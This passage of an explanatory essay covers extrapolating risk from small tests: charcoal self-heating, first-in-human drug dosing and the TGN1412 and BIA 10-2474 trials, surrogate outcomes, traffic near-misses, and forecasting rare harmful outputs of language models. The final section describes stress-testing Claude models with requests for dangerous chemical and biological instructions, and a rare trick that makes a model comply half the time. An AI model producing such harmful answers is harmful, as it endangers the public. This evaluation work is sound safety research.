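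The theory comes from David Frank-Kamenetskii, a Soviet physicist who extended Semenov's balance to materials that nobody stirs. Heat has to travel through the pile to escape, so the centre gets hottest. The pile runs away if each kilogram produces more heat than

q = δ × λ × R × T² / (ρ × r² × E)

where λ is the material's thermal conductivity, ρ its density, r half the width of the pile, and δ a number that depends on the shape, about 2.5 for a cube.

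A cube of 27 cubic metres is 3 metres wide, 30 times as wide as the test cube. Because the formula contains r², the large cube can tolerate only about a 900th as much heat per kilogram, with a small further correction for temperature. A reaction slows by that factor when cooled from 140 °C to 50 °C if its activation energy is about 90 kJ per mole. The manual's limits for smaller packages, 120 °C for up to 3 cubic metres and 100 °C for up to 450 litres, fit roughly the same activation energy.

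Test N.4 doesn't measure the activation energy, so an assessor who relies on it is assuming a value. If a material only just passes, the large cube could ignite at about 30 °C with an activation energy of 70 kJ per mole, but would be safe up to about 64 °C with one of 110 kJ per mole. The extrapolation also assumes that the same reaction dominates at both temperatures, that enough air reaches the centre, that the cargo has the same density and moisture as the sample, and that nobody loads it hot.

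Schmidt and colleagues, at the German materials institute BAM and the chemical company BASF, checked the theory with much larger samples of a plastic called PVP. The highest temperature at which a sample didn't ignite fell from 141.8 °C for 0.14 litres to 75.1 °C for 932 litres. At 77.4 °C, the largest sample took about 95 days to ignite. Extrapolating from samples of up to a litre gave a limit of 25 or 40 °C for 27 cubic metres, depending on the formula. Including the large samples raised that limit to 52 or 54 °C. Extrapolating from small samples was therefore cautious, probably because oxygen ran low in the middle of the large ones. The researchers had tested several sizes, though, so they could measure the activation energy instead of assuming it.

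The standard test, N.4, has underestimated the danger of charcoal itself. In November 2015 a container of Indonesian charcoal caught fire on the MSC Katrina near Hamburg. The charcoal had passed the test, and when investigators repeated it, the sample got only about 6 degrees hotter than the oven. *Charcoal cargo fire on the containerships MSC Katrina in the Elbe estuary* (2018), by Germany's marine accident investigators (BSU), gives an expert's calculation that 27 cubic metres of the charcoal could ignite at 41 °C. The container held about twice that volume.

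By the expert's figures, the whole container produced only 28 watts at 25 °C and 183 watts at 50 °C. That increase implies an activation energy of about 60 kJ per mole, which would explain how the charcoal could pass the test at 140 °C and still be dangerous at 41 °C. With no heat escaping, the charcoal would have taken 72 days to reach thermal runaway at 40 °C and 32 days at 50 °C. In a computer model of the container, charcoal loaded at 45 °C ran away after 52 days, the length of the actual journey. This match is only limited support for the model, because nobody had recorded the cargo's real temperature.

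Charcoal was linked to 68 fires on container ships between 2015 and 2022, according to Transport Journal's *Stricter safety measures for charcoal shipments*. The fire investigator Jim Mercurio reports that his firm has seen many cargoes burn even though they were reportedly exempt from the dangerous goods code because of test N.4. The International Maritime Organization changed the rules after more than five years of intense debate, according to BIMCO's *Charcoal shipment in packaged form* (2024). Since January 1, 2026, shippers can no longer use the test to exempt charcoal from the code, according to the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MIN 715 (M) Carriage of Cargoes* (2024).

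*Updated IMDG Code Requirements for the Carriage of Charcoal* (Mercurio, 2025) reproduces the new rules, which limit several of the quantities that matter in the theory. Producers must normally either leave fresh charcoal in the open air for 14 days, so that its most reactive parts oxidise before packing, or treat it with steam and pack it under an inert gas. They may pack it only at 40 °C or below. Inside a container, the stack should be either no more than 1.5 metres high or divided into blocks of at most 16 cubic metres with air gaps between them. Mercurio still expects some fires, partly because shippers will continue to declare charcoal as something else.

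## Going from animals and volunteers to patients

Drug developers use a scaling rule to turn a dose that was harmless in animals into a first dose for people. Like the rules for reactors and charcoal, it depends on surface area. The resulting dose can still be dangerous if the drug acts differently in people than in animals.

### The first human dose

The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) describes the standard method for setting the starting dose in healthy volunteers. For each species, toxicologists find the no observed adverse effect level, or NOAEL, which is the highest dose that causes no significant increase in harm. They convert each NOAEL into a human equivalent dose and take the lowest, unless they have reason to think another species is more relevant. Then they divide that dose by a safety factor, normally 10.

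Suppose the NOAEL is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in both rats and monkeys. The method assumes that doses are equivalent when they are equal per square metre of body surface. A rat has a square metre of surface for every 6 kilograms of weight, a monkey for every 12, and a human for every 37. The rat result converts to 50 × 6/37, or about 8 mg/kg, and the monkey result to about 16 mg/kg. Dividing the lower figure by 10 gives 0.8 mg/kg, or 48 milligrams for a person weighing 60 kilograms.

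The surface-area rule comes mainly from studies of cancer drugs that compared toxic doses in animals with the highest doses patients could tolerate. Surface area rises roughly with body weight to the power 0.67, but later analyses of the same drugs found that an exponent of 0.75 fitted better. The FDA kept 0.67 because it gives lower starting doses and because nobody had data showing which exponent suits NOAELs. With 0.75, the starting dose calculated from rats would be 57 percent higher.

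The safety factor of 10 is a convention. It has to cover people who are more sensitive than the animals, differences in how bodies absorb and break down the drug, and harms that animals can't report, such as headaches. The FDA advises a larger factor, with the size left to judgement, if the harm is irreversible or comes without warning, if toxicity rises steeply with dose, if the drug acts on a new target, or if the animals may barely respond to the drug.

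Another approach is to estimate the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans, called the minimum anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL. In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation for a British industry taskforce, Sims asks why anyone would start with the highest dose they think is safe when they could start with the lowest they think is active. Her main example is the drug TGN1412.

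### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat autoimmune diseases and a blood cancer. It attached to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which direct much of the immune response. T cells normally need another signal besides the one from CD28 to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them without it.

Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks. Converted by body surface area, that equals a human dose of 16 mg/kg, and the usual safety factor of 10 would have given a first dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero chose 0.1 mg/kg, a safety factor of 160. The FDA's guidance recommends converting by body weight for proteins as large as this one, and on that basis the dose was 500 times lower than the one the monkeys had tolerated.

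The dose looks much less cautious when compared with the amount of drug needed to act on human cells. For a man of 70 kilograms, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 milligrams. Spread through 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre. TGN1412 occupies half the CD28 receptors at 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so the share it would occupy is roughly 18.7/(18.7 + 1.88), or 91 percent. Sims considers this potentially acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but suggests staying below 10 percent for one that activates CD28. Her alternatives were far lower than the dose TeGenero used:

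| Basis for the first dose | mg/kg |
|---|---|
| Monkey NOAEL with the usual safety factor | 1.6 |
| Dose in the trial | 0.1 |
| Lowest active concentration of a related mouse antibody on human T cells | 0.003 |
| 10 percent of receptors occupied | 0.001 |

Researchers later measured the occupancy directly and found it was about 45 to 80 percent at the trial dose, lower than the calculated figure but still far above 10 percent.

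On March 13, 2006, staff at a private research unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London gave TGN1412 to six healthy men and a placebo to two. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received the drug at 8:00 and the other five received it at ten-minute intervals from 8:20 to 9:00.

*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and that all six had back pain within 95 minutes. If the staff had waited two hours after infusing the first man before infusing the second, they would probably have stopped the trial with only one person hurt.

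The drug had triggered a massive release of cytokines, proteins that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours the men were critically ill, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16, and one of the six had dead tissue on his fingers and toes. Blood samples had gone to an outside laboratory, so the doctors didn't have the results while the men were getting worse.

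TeGenero had considered this kind of reaction. A letter to the ethics committee on its notepaper described the risk as low but impossible to exclude completely. According to the Royal Statistical Society, the regulator's medical assessor did not question the interval between dosing one man and the next.

### Why the monkeys stayed well

Inspectors found no contamination and no error in manufacture or dosing. Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that a government expert group concluded TGN1412 had harmed the men by acting on its intended target. It was still unclear why the drug had not caused the same reaction in monkeys, which have the same target.

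One early suggestion was that the monkeys' CD28 had a slightly different shape. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* ruled this out by sequencing the gene in 25 monkeys. The part of the receptor outside the cell was identical in monkeys and humans, and TGN1412 attached to both species' T cells about equally well. But the monkey cells did not show the rise in calcium that signals activation.

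Later work found a likely explanation in CD4 effector memory cells, a class of T cells that have already encountered an infection. In humans, these cells carry CD28, and they released cytokines when researchers exposed them to TGN1412. In the monkeys used for safety testing, these cells lack CD28, so the drug could not activate them.

There were some reasons for doubt before the trial. Based on results in rodents, TeGenero expected TGN1412 to act mainly on regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system. This selectivity was surprising because most human T cells carry CD28, and the Royal Statistical Society suggests that the failure to investigate it may have been the root cause. Attarwala (2010) also reports in *TGN1412* that the animals' cytokines had risen moderately, though the animals did not fall ill.

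### New rules, and a failure they would have missed

From May 2006 the British regulator sought outside expert advice before it approved a first human trial of any antibody or other new kind of immune drug. Commentators had reassured the public that serious reactions in first trials were rare, but the evidence came mainly from trials of conventional chemical drugs. The regulator's review of antibodies covered only 40 first trials since May 2004. Even if none of them had harmed anyone, by the rule of three serious reactions could still occur in up to about 7 percent of such trials.

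The *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), a revision of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) guideline from 2007, recommends that healthy volunteers normally start below the dose expected to be active. One person should receive the drug first, and staff should then wait and review the results before treating the rest of the group. In healthy volunteers, dosing stops if the drug may have caused one serious reaction, or two reactions in the same group that are severe but don't meet the formal definition of serious.

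Treating one person first protects the others only if the harm appears during the wait. BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like substance the body makes. In a French trial, some volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others up to 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without serious harm. The next group took 50 milligrams a day, and the first participant fell ill on the fifth day. By then he had taken 250 milligrams, only a quarter more than the previous group took over ten days. One participant died and five went to hospital in January 2016, according to *Elevated Brain Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase Induces Depressive-Like Phenotypes in Rodent Models*.

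*Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the FDA and the EMA investigated for nearly 18 months and concluded that the drug caused the harm by acting on something other than FAAH. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH blockers without similar harm. A starting dose based on the intended target would therefore have offered little protection. A limit on the highest dose might have helped, because 50 milligrams a day was well above the amount needed to block FAAH. The EMA now wants every trial to set a maximum exposure in advance, taking into account the point at which the target is fully blocked and a higher dose should add no benefit.

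*Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* describes animal deaths in Bial's studies to find the highest tolerable dose, and unsteadiness and weakness even at doses below the toxic range. In hindsight these look like warnings of harm to the brain. To judge them beforehand, an assessor would have needed to know how often drugs that cause such signs in animals also harm people.

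### What animal results predict

The best-known study of how well animal tests predict harm in people is *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson et al., 2000). Twelve drug companies supplied 150 compounds that had caused 221 kinds of harm in people. Animals had shown the same harm in 71 percent of cases. Tests in non-rodents alone, mostly dogs and monkeys, predicted 63 percent, and tests in rodents alone predicted 43 percent. Of the matching signs, 94 percent first appeared in animal studies lasting a month or less.

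The 71 percent is the share of known human harms that also appeared in animals, though people often quote it as the accuracy of animal tests. Because the study started from harms in people, it could not count false alarms. Most drugs that badly injured animals never reached people, so the study also left out the cases in which animal tests may have been most useful.

*Current Nonclinical Testing Paradigm Enables Safe Entry to First-in-Human Clinical Trials* (Monticello and colleagues, 2017) avoided the first problem by comparing animal results with Phase 1 trials for 182 drugs, whether or not the drugs had harmed anyone. The comparison was made separately for each organ system. Animals had shown a problem in 48 percent of the cases where people had one, and no problem in 84 percent of the cases where people had none. People had a problem in 43 percent of the cases where animals had one, and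 no problem in 86 percent of the cases where animals had none.

In Monticello and colleagues' data, a clean animal result reduces the chance of harm in people only from 20 to about 13 percent, whereas a bad one raises it to 43 percent. They concluded that a clean animal result strongly predicts a clean result in people, which is generous because their figures imply that about 80 percent of the drugs caused no problem in people anyway. Phase 1 trials are also small and short, so some of the drugs that looked harmless may have gone on to injure patients.

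Bailey, Thew and Balls, critics of animal testing, found a larger imbalance in a 2013 study of dogs that used data on 2,366 drugs. A toxic effect in dogs often meant that the same effect was much more likely in people. But if a drug had a 70 percent chance of not causing a particular toxic effect in people, finding no such effect in dogs raised that chance to only 72 percent.

Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, shows how a negative finding can mislead. According to Attarwala, mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks had tolerated doses a hundred times the human dose without similar harm. A pilot study in 43 patients, lasting two or four weeks, also seemed to show no serious harm. In the 13th week of the next trial, a patient's liver began to fail. The researchers stopped the drug, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage, and five of them died. In a later study, woodchucks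 infected with hepatitis B began losing weight and showing the same kind of cell damage at about the 12th week. So researchers could have detected the danger in at least one animal model if they had continued the test for long enough.

### The extrapolator's circle

Figures like these describe drugs on average, but an assessor has to decide whether a particular animal is a good model for a particular drug. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the problem with making this decision the extrapolator's circle. To know that a drug acts in people as it does in monkeys, we seem to need to know already how it acts in people, which would make testing it in monkeys unnecessary.

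Steel answers with a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the chain of steps that leads from the dose to the harm in the animal. They then compare animals and people only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. If any earlier difference would necessarily show up at a later step, they only need to compare the later step. This avoids the circle because checking a few steps takes much less knowledge about people than observing the final harm, and researchers can often do it with blood samples or cells.

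He illustrates this with aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. Researchers compared how the livers of rats, mice and humans process the poison and how much of it binds to DNA. The comparison suggested that rats are a better model for humans than mice are.

TGN1412 shows both the value of the method and its main weakness. TeGenero compared the receptor in monkeys and humans, and how strongly the drug attached to it, and both matched. The calcium test, which checks the next step, would have revealed a difference between monkey and human cells without putting anyone at risk. But the company had to know to check that step. *Problems with Using Mechanisms to Solve the Problem of Extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) raises a similar objection, that our knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and that a mechanism we do understand may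 behave differently in new circumstances. The difficulty was worse with BIA 10-2474, because nobody had identified the chain of steps that led to the harm.

Comparing mechanisms is therefore better for ruling out an animal model than for validating one. One important difference can be enough to reject a model, but however many steps match, the two species may still differ at a step nobody examined.

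### Replacing the animals

If animals are such uncertain models, testing on human cells from the start may be better. A US law of December 2022 allows companies to use cell tests or computer models instead of animal tests to support a first human trial. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies.

European law already calls for methods that don't use live animals wherever a scientifically satisfactory one exists. The EMA encourages tests on human cells if they are relevant and "sufficiently validated", but in its guideline it still expects animal data when a company sets the first human dose. In a November 2025 strategy, the British government aims for a cut of at least 35 percent by 2030 in the use of dogs and primates in dedicated studies of how the body processes drugs.

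Some of the evidence for replacements for animal tests is impressive. *Performance Assessment and Economic Analysis of a Human Liver-Chip for Predictive Toxicology* (Ewart et al., 2022) reports tests of 27 drugs on small devices containing living human liver cells. The chips detected 87 percent of the drugs that injure the liver, including some that had passed animal tests, and raised no false alarms. However, many of the researchers worked for Emulate, which makes the chips, and the sample was small. Even if half the drugs had been harmless, finding no false alarms would be compatible with the chips wrongly flagging about one in five harmless drugs.

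Passini and colleagues (2017) used a computer model to simulate the effects of 62 drugs on human heart cells. The model predicted which drugs cause dangerous heart rhythms with 89 percent accuracy, compared with up to 75 percent for animal tests. Both this model and the liver chip test for a known kind of harm in one organ. Neither is likely to detect an unexpected brain injury, which a study in whole animals might reveal.

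Tests on human cells can also give false reassurance. Attarwala notes that TGN1412 had passed tests on human white blood cells. Researchers later got the cells to release large amounts of cytokines by fixing the antibody to the surface of the dish instead of dissolving it in the liquid. The cells had always carried the right receptor, but the first tests did not present the antibody in a way that set off the reaction.

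## Predicting severe failures from mild ones

Because severe failures are often too rare to count, assessors in many fields estimate their rate from mild ones. Suppose 100 phones in a million overheat and one in 50 of those catches fire. The estimate is then two fires per million phones, even though a test of 100,000 phones would produce about ten that overheat and probably no fire.

This calculation multiplies the rate of mild failures by the chance that a mild failure escalates. It works if both kinds of failure have the same causes and the chance of escalation is stable. The test usually measures only the rate of mild failures. If ten batteries overheat and none catches fire, the chance of escalation could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The figure of one in 50 therefore has to come from another source, such as an older phone's record, and the assessor has to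 argue that it still applies.

### Fewer complaints and more fires

Suppose a company sells electric heaters and receives 1,000 complaints of overheating a year. Nearly all are about a thermostat that lets the casing get too hot, which starts a fire in one case in 10,000. Ten are about a loose cable connection, which starts a fire in one case in ten. The company improves the thermostat and switches to a cheaper connector.

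| Fault | Complaints before | Complaints after | Chance of a fire | Fires before | Fires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 990 | 478 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Loose connection | 10 | 22 | 1 in 10 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Complaints fall by half while the expected number of fires doubles. An assessor who applied the old overall ratio of 1.1 fires per 1,000 complaints would predict 0.55 fires a year, about a quarter of the true figure. Counting the complaints about each fault separately would reveal the problem, because complaints about loose connections have more than doubled.

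The chance that a fault will escalate can also change while the fault stays the same. For example, a software bug in the Therac radiation machines became deadly once the manufacturer removed the protective circuits.

### Heinrich's ratio

The best-known version of this inference comes from workplace safety. Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses (accidents that hurt nobody). Safety managers usually draw these ratios as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

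The evidence for the ratio is weak. Insurers hear mainly about accidents that lead to claims, so the figure of 300 near misses is probably the least reliable of the three. Later researchers have been unable to replicate Heinrich's work. A single ratio is also implausible for jobs as different as typing and roofing.

Managers have often drawn a stronger conclusion from the triangle, that preventing small injuries will prevent serious ones in the same proportion. ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, argues that US injury statistics and many companies' records cast doubt on this.

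In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used federal records from 2000 to 2012 to test whether near misses and injuries at 27,446 American mines predicted later deaths at the same mines. Earlier events did predict deaths, and more severe events raised the chance of a death more, as Heinrich's triangle implies. But the pattern depended on how the researchers divided events by severity.

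This is good evidence that a mine with many injuries deserves an inspector's attention, but much weaker evidence that preventing minor injuries will prevent deaths. A badly run mine may have both more cut hands and more roof collapses, but gloves would reduce only the cut hands. The Campbell Institute, part of America's National Safety Council, has since proposed a revised model. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* describes it as based on root causes and the circumstances of each incident.

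### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then examined safety at BP's five US refineries. Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25 accidents, was a member of the panel.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls, from process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions. BP had greatly reduced its personal injury rates before the disaster. In a statement quoted in *BP ignored big safety issues* (Porretto, 2007), the panel concluded that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable. A summary by the US Department of Energy (2007) described the result as "a false sense of confidence".

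BP's injury figures may have been accurate, but they mostly counted accidents with different causes from the severe ones, like the thermostat complaints in the heater example. Handrails and better boots prevent falls, but they don't keep flammable liquid inside a pipe. The injury rate was not BP's only problem, though. The Chemical Safety Board blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of the company.

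A small leak is a better warning of an explosion than a sprained ankle is, because an explosion often starts with a leak. The industry later adopted process safety indicators in four tiers, ranging from events that have already done harm to early signs of trouble. The Chemical Safety Board found the framework useful but noted that only the first two tiers are standardised as rates per hour worked. Companies therefore can't easily compare their early signs with each other's, though these are the most common and the most useful for prevention.

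### Drugs that steadied the heart

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Those who have them are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives.

The researchers first gave each patient one of three drugs and used a portable heart monitor to check whether it suppressed extra heartbeats. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727. They randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. So everyone in the comparison had already responded well by the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

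*Preliminary report* gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 33 (4.5 percent) | 9 (1.2 percent) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7 percent) | 22 (3.0 percent) |

*Preliminary report* (1989) explains that the researchers stopped this part of the trial. The drugs had caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

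Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients and had seen no sign of this danger. When a heart patient dies suddenly, doctors can easily blame the disease, and only a comparison group shows that too many patients are dying.

Milder harms did not predict the deaths in CAST either. In the final results, fainting, non-fatal rhythm disturbances and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in both groups. An assessor who had estimated deaths from those events would have concluded that the drugs made no difference.

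### What makes a surrogate valid

The extra heartbeats did predict death, in the sense that patients who had more of them were more likely to die. For a surrogate, that isn't enough. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter test, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out as

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the rate of the final outcome, such as death, at time t, S is the patient's record on the surrogate up to then, and Z is the treatment. The equation means that patients with the same surrogate record have the same risk whichever treatment they received. Extra beats fail this test as a surrogate if the drug that suppresses them also damages the heart in another way.

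Prentice's condition is very hard to verify, so statisticians now usually analyze many trials together. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions. The first is whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the final outcome. The second is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more. An assessor can use the surrogate to judge a new treatment only if the answer to the second question is yes.

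Breast cancer research shows that a surrogate can predict outcomes for individual patients without reliably predicting the effects of treatments. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and sometimes no tumour remains by the time of the operation. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumour had disappeared had a 56 percent lower rate of relapse and other serious events. But treatments that made more tumours disappear did not reliably reduce those events. Differences in how often tumours disappeared explained only 3 percent of the variation in the treatments' effects on relapse and other serious events.

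Survival without a relapse did much better as a surrogate for overall survival in patients with HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with its own targeted drugs. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, it explained 85 percent of the variation, with an interval from 67 to 100 percent. Using it also saves years, because it took about six years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die, and about 13 for a fifth to die.

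Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a surrogate can predict patients' survival well but predict a treatment's effect on survival badly. The treatment may affect survival directly, as the drugs in CAST apparently did. Healthier patients may do well on both the surrogate and survival, whatever treatment they receive. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate, for instance by giving stronger drugs after surgery to patients whose tumours remain, which reduces the difference in survival.

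A valid surrogate can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease got worse explained 98 percent of the variation in survival effects across ten older trials. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46 percent. Buyse and colleagues suggest that this can happen as more drugs become available for patients whose disease has got worse. This corresponds to a change in the chance of escalation in the phone example.

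Regulators don't always have this evidence. According to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* (2024), Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked at 37 surrogates that the FDA lists for chronic diseases other than cancer, and for 22 of them found no combined analysis of trials linking the surrogate to a clinical outcome. Some of these surrogates may be sound, but a treatment can improve a surrogate while patients do worse. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* gives the example of fluoride treatment for osteoporosis, which made patients' bones denser, yet they had more fractures.

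An engineer can make a similar check with past versions of a product. If the versions with fewer mild failures also had fewer severe ones, mild failures are a reasonable guide to severe failures in the next version. Finding that customers with many mild problems also have more severe ones is weaker evidence, for the same reason as with the mines.

### Near-collisions on the road

Traffic engineers can wait years for enough crashes to judge a single junction, so they often count near-collisions, which they call traffic conflicts. A common measure is the post-encroachment time, which is the time from one vehicle leaving a spot to another arriving there. A value of zero or less means they collided.

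The simplest method estimates crashes by multiplying the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts. As with Heinrich's triangle, a ratio measured in one setting may not hold in another. Waymo reports that its cars have 82 percent fewer airbag crashes than human drivers and about 95 percent fewer serious crashes. Applying the human ratio of serious crashes to airbag crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes for Waymo instead of three.

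Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of rare floods, avoids the fixed ratio. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the theory estimates the chance of a crash from how the closeness of near-collisions varies, without using crash records.

Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 gaps under 3 seconds each week, 200 under 2.5 seconds and 40 under 2 seconds. Each time the threshold drops by half a second, the number falls to a fifth. If that continues down to a gap of zero, which is a crash, the junction will have 0.064 crashes a week, or about three a year.

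Engineers usually fit a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. The share of recorded gaps that fall short of the threshold by more than y seconds is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how quickly close calls become rarer as they get more severe, and the shape ξ determines whether that decline slows down or speeds up. When ξ is zero, the rate of decline is constant, as in the example (σ = 0.31 seconds). The predicted number of crashes is very sensitive to ξ. With the same σ, a ξ of 0.1 gives about 60 crashes a year at our junction, and a ξ of −0.1 gives practically none.

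The method also assumes that the pattern continues smoothly to the point of collision. The pattern may not hold if drivers brake hard once a gap becomes frightening, or if most crashes involve someone who never saw the other car. Those crashes may have few matching near misses.

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) compared such estimates with real crashes at 12 junctions with traffic lights. They observed each junction for eight hours and predicted its rate of right-angle collisions. At seven junctions, the prediction fell within the confidence interval from past crash counts. If those were 95 percent intervals and the predictions had been exact, about 11 should have fallen inside. The intervals are wide because crashes are rare at any one junction, so the result is promising but not very precise.

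Eight hours was probably too short. *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, a Purdue University study of the same method, used a simulation to estimate that a few weeks of observation would be about as precise as three years of crash counts. That would be much faster if the curve has the right shape. More observation reduces random error, but it can't correct a false assumption about how near misses turn into crashes.

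Self-driving cars now supply much more data on near-collisions. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Anis et al., 2026) estimates crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from near-collisions recorded by automated vehicles' sensors.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. OpenAI's deployment simulation counted the bad replies that actually appeared, but this doesn't help when a test is too small to produce any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. For a specific harmful sentence, researchers can calculate this from the probability the model assigns to each word, even if the model never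 writes the sentence.

The method then extrapolates from the most dangerous test queries to the most dangerous one that users are likely to send:

1. For each test query, convert the elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.

2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high.

3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to such a line. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

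4. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. The forecast score is Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

5. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst one in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, with a tenfold increase in queries. Two more such steps bring it to about −1.8, so the forecast probability for the worst query in 100,000 is about one in 60. A test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found no failures.

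Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this with requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each and used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst among up to 90,000 others. The models were two versions of Claude from 2024 and their base models.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. When the researchers went from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 percent. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

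The average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, however, and mistaking one in a trillion for one in a billion may not affect any decision.

A developer may care more about whether any user gets a harmful answer than about the single worst query. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the chances that each query gets a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even if every p is low. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance, the combined chance is 63 percent. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the bell curve.

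Most of these tests used one exact harmful sentence, but a user could get the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. For multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, their forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points, which rose to 14 when no test prompt had made the model favour the bad action.

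### Failures missing from the test set

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. They didn't study what happens if users start asking different questions. Even without such a change, a small test can miss a rare kind of query that appears in deployment.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the method normally errs on the safe side by overestimating the risk, because it fits a line to only ten noisy points. For a deployment 100 times as large as the test, the forecast score is too high on average by about as much as the worst score would rise if that deployment grew by a further factor of 4.6.

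If the scores don't follow a straight line, the extrapolation can be too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum examined real conversations from the public WildChat collection and found that the shape of the curve varied greatly between measures of risk and between test sizes, so no single correction would work for all of them.

A rare kind of failure can produce a dangerous underestimate. If a fraction ε of queries triggers it, the chance that m test queries miss it and N deployment queries include it is

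(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model give a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of including no such query. A deployment of 100,000 queries will almost certainly include some, with an average of ten, producing five harmful answers. If the other queries are those in the earlier example, a test that missed the trick would still lead to a forecast that the worst query has a one in 60 chance of producing a harmful answer, although the actual chance is one in two.

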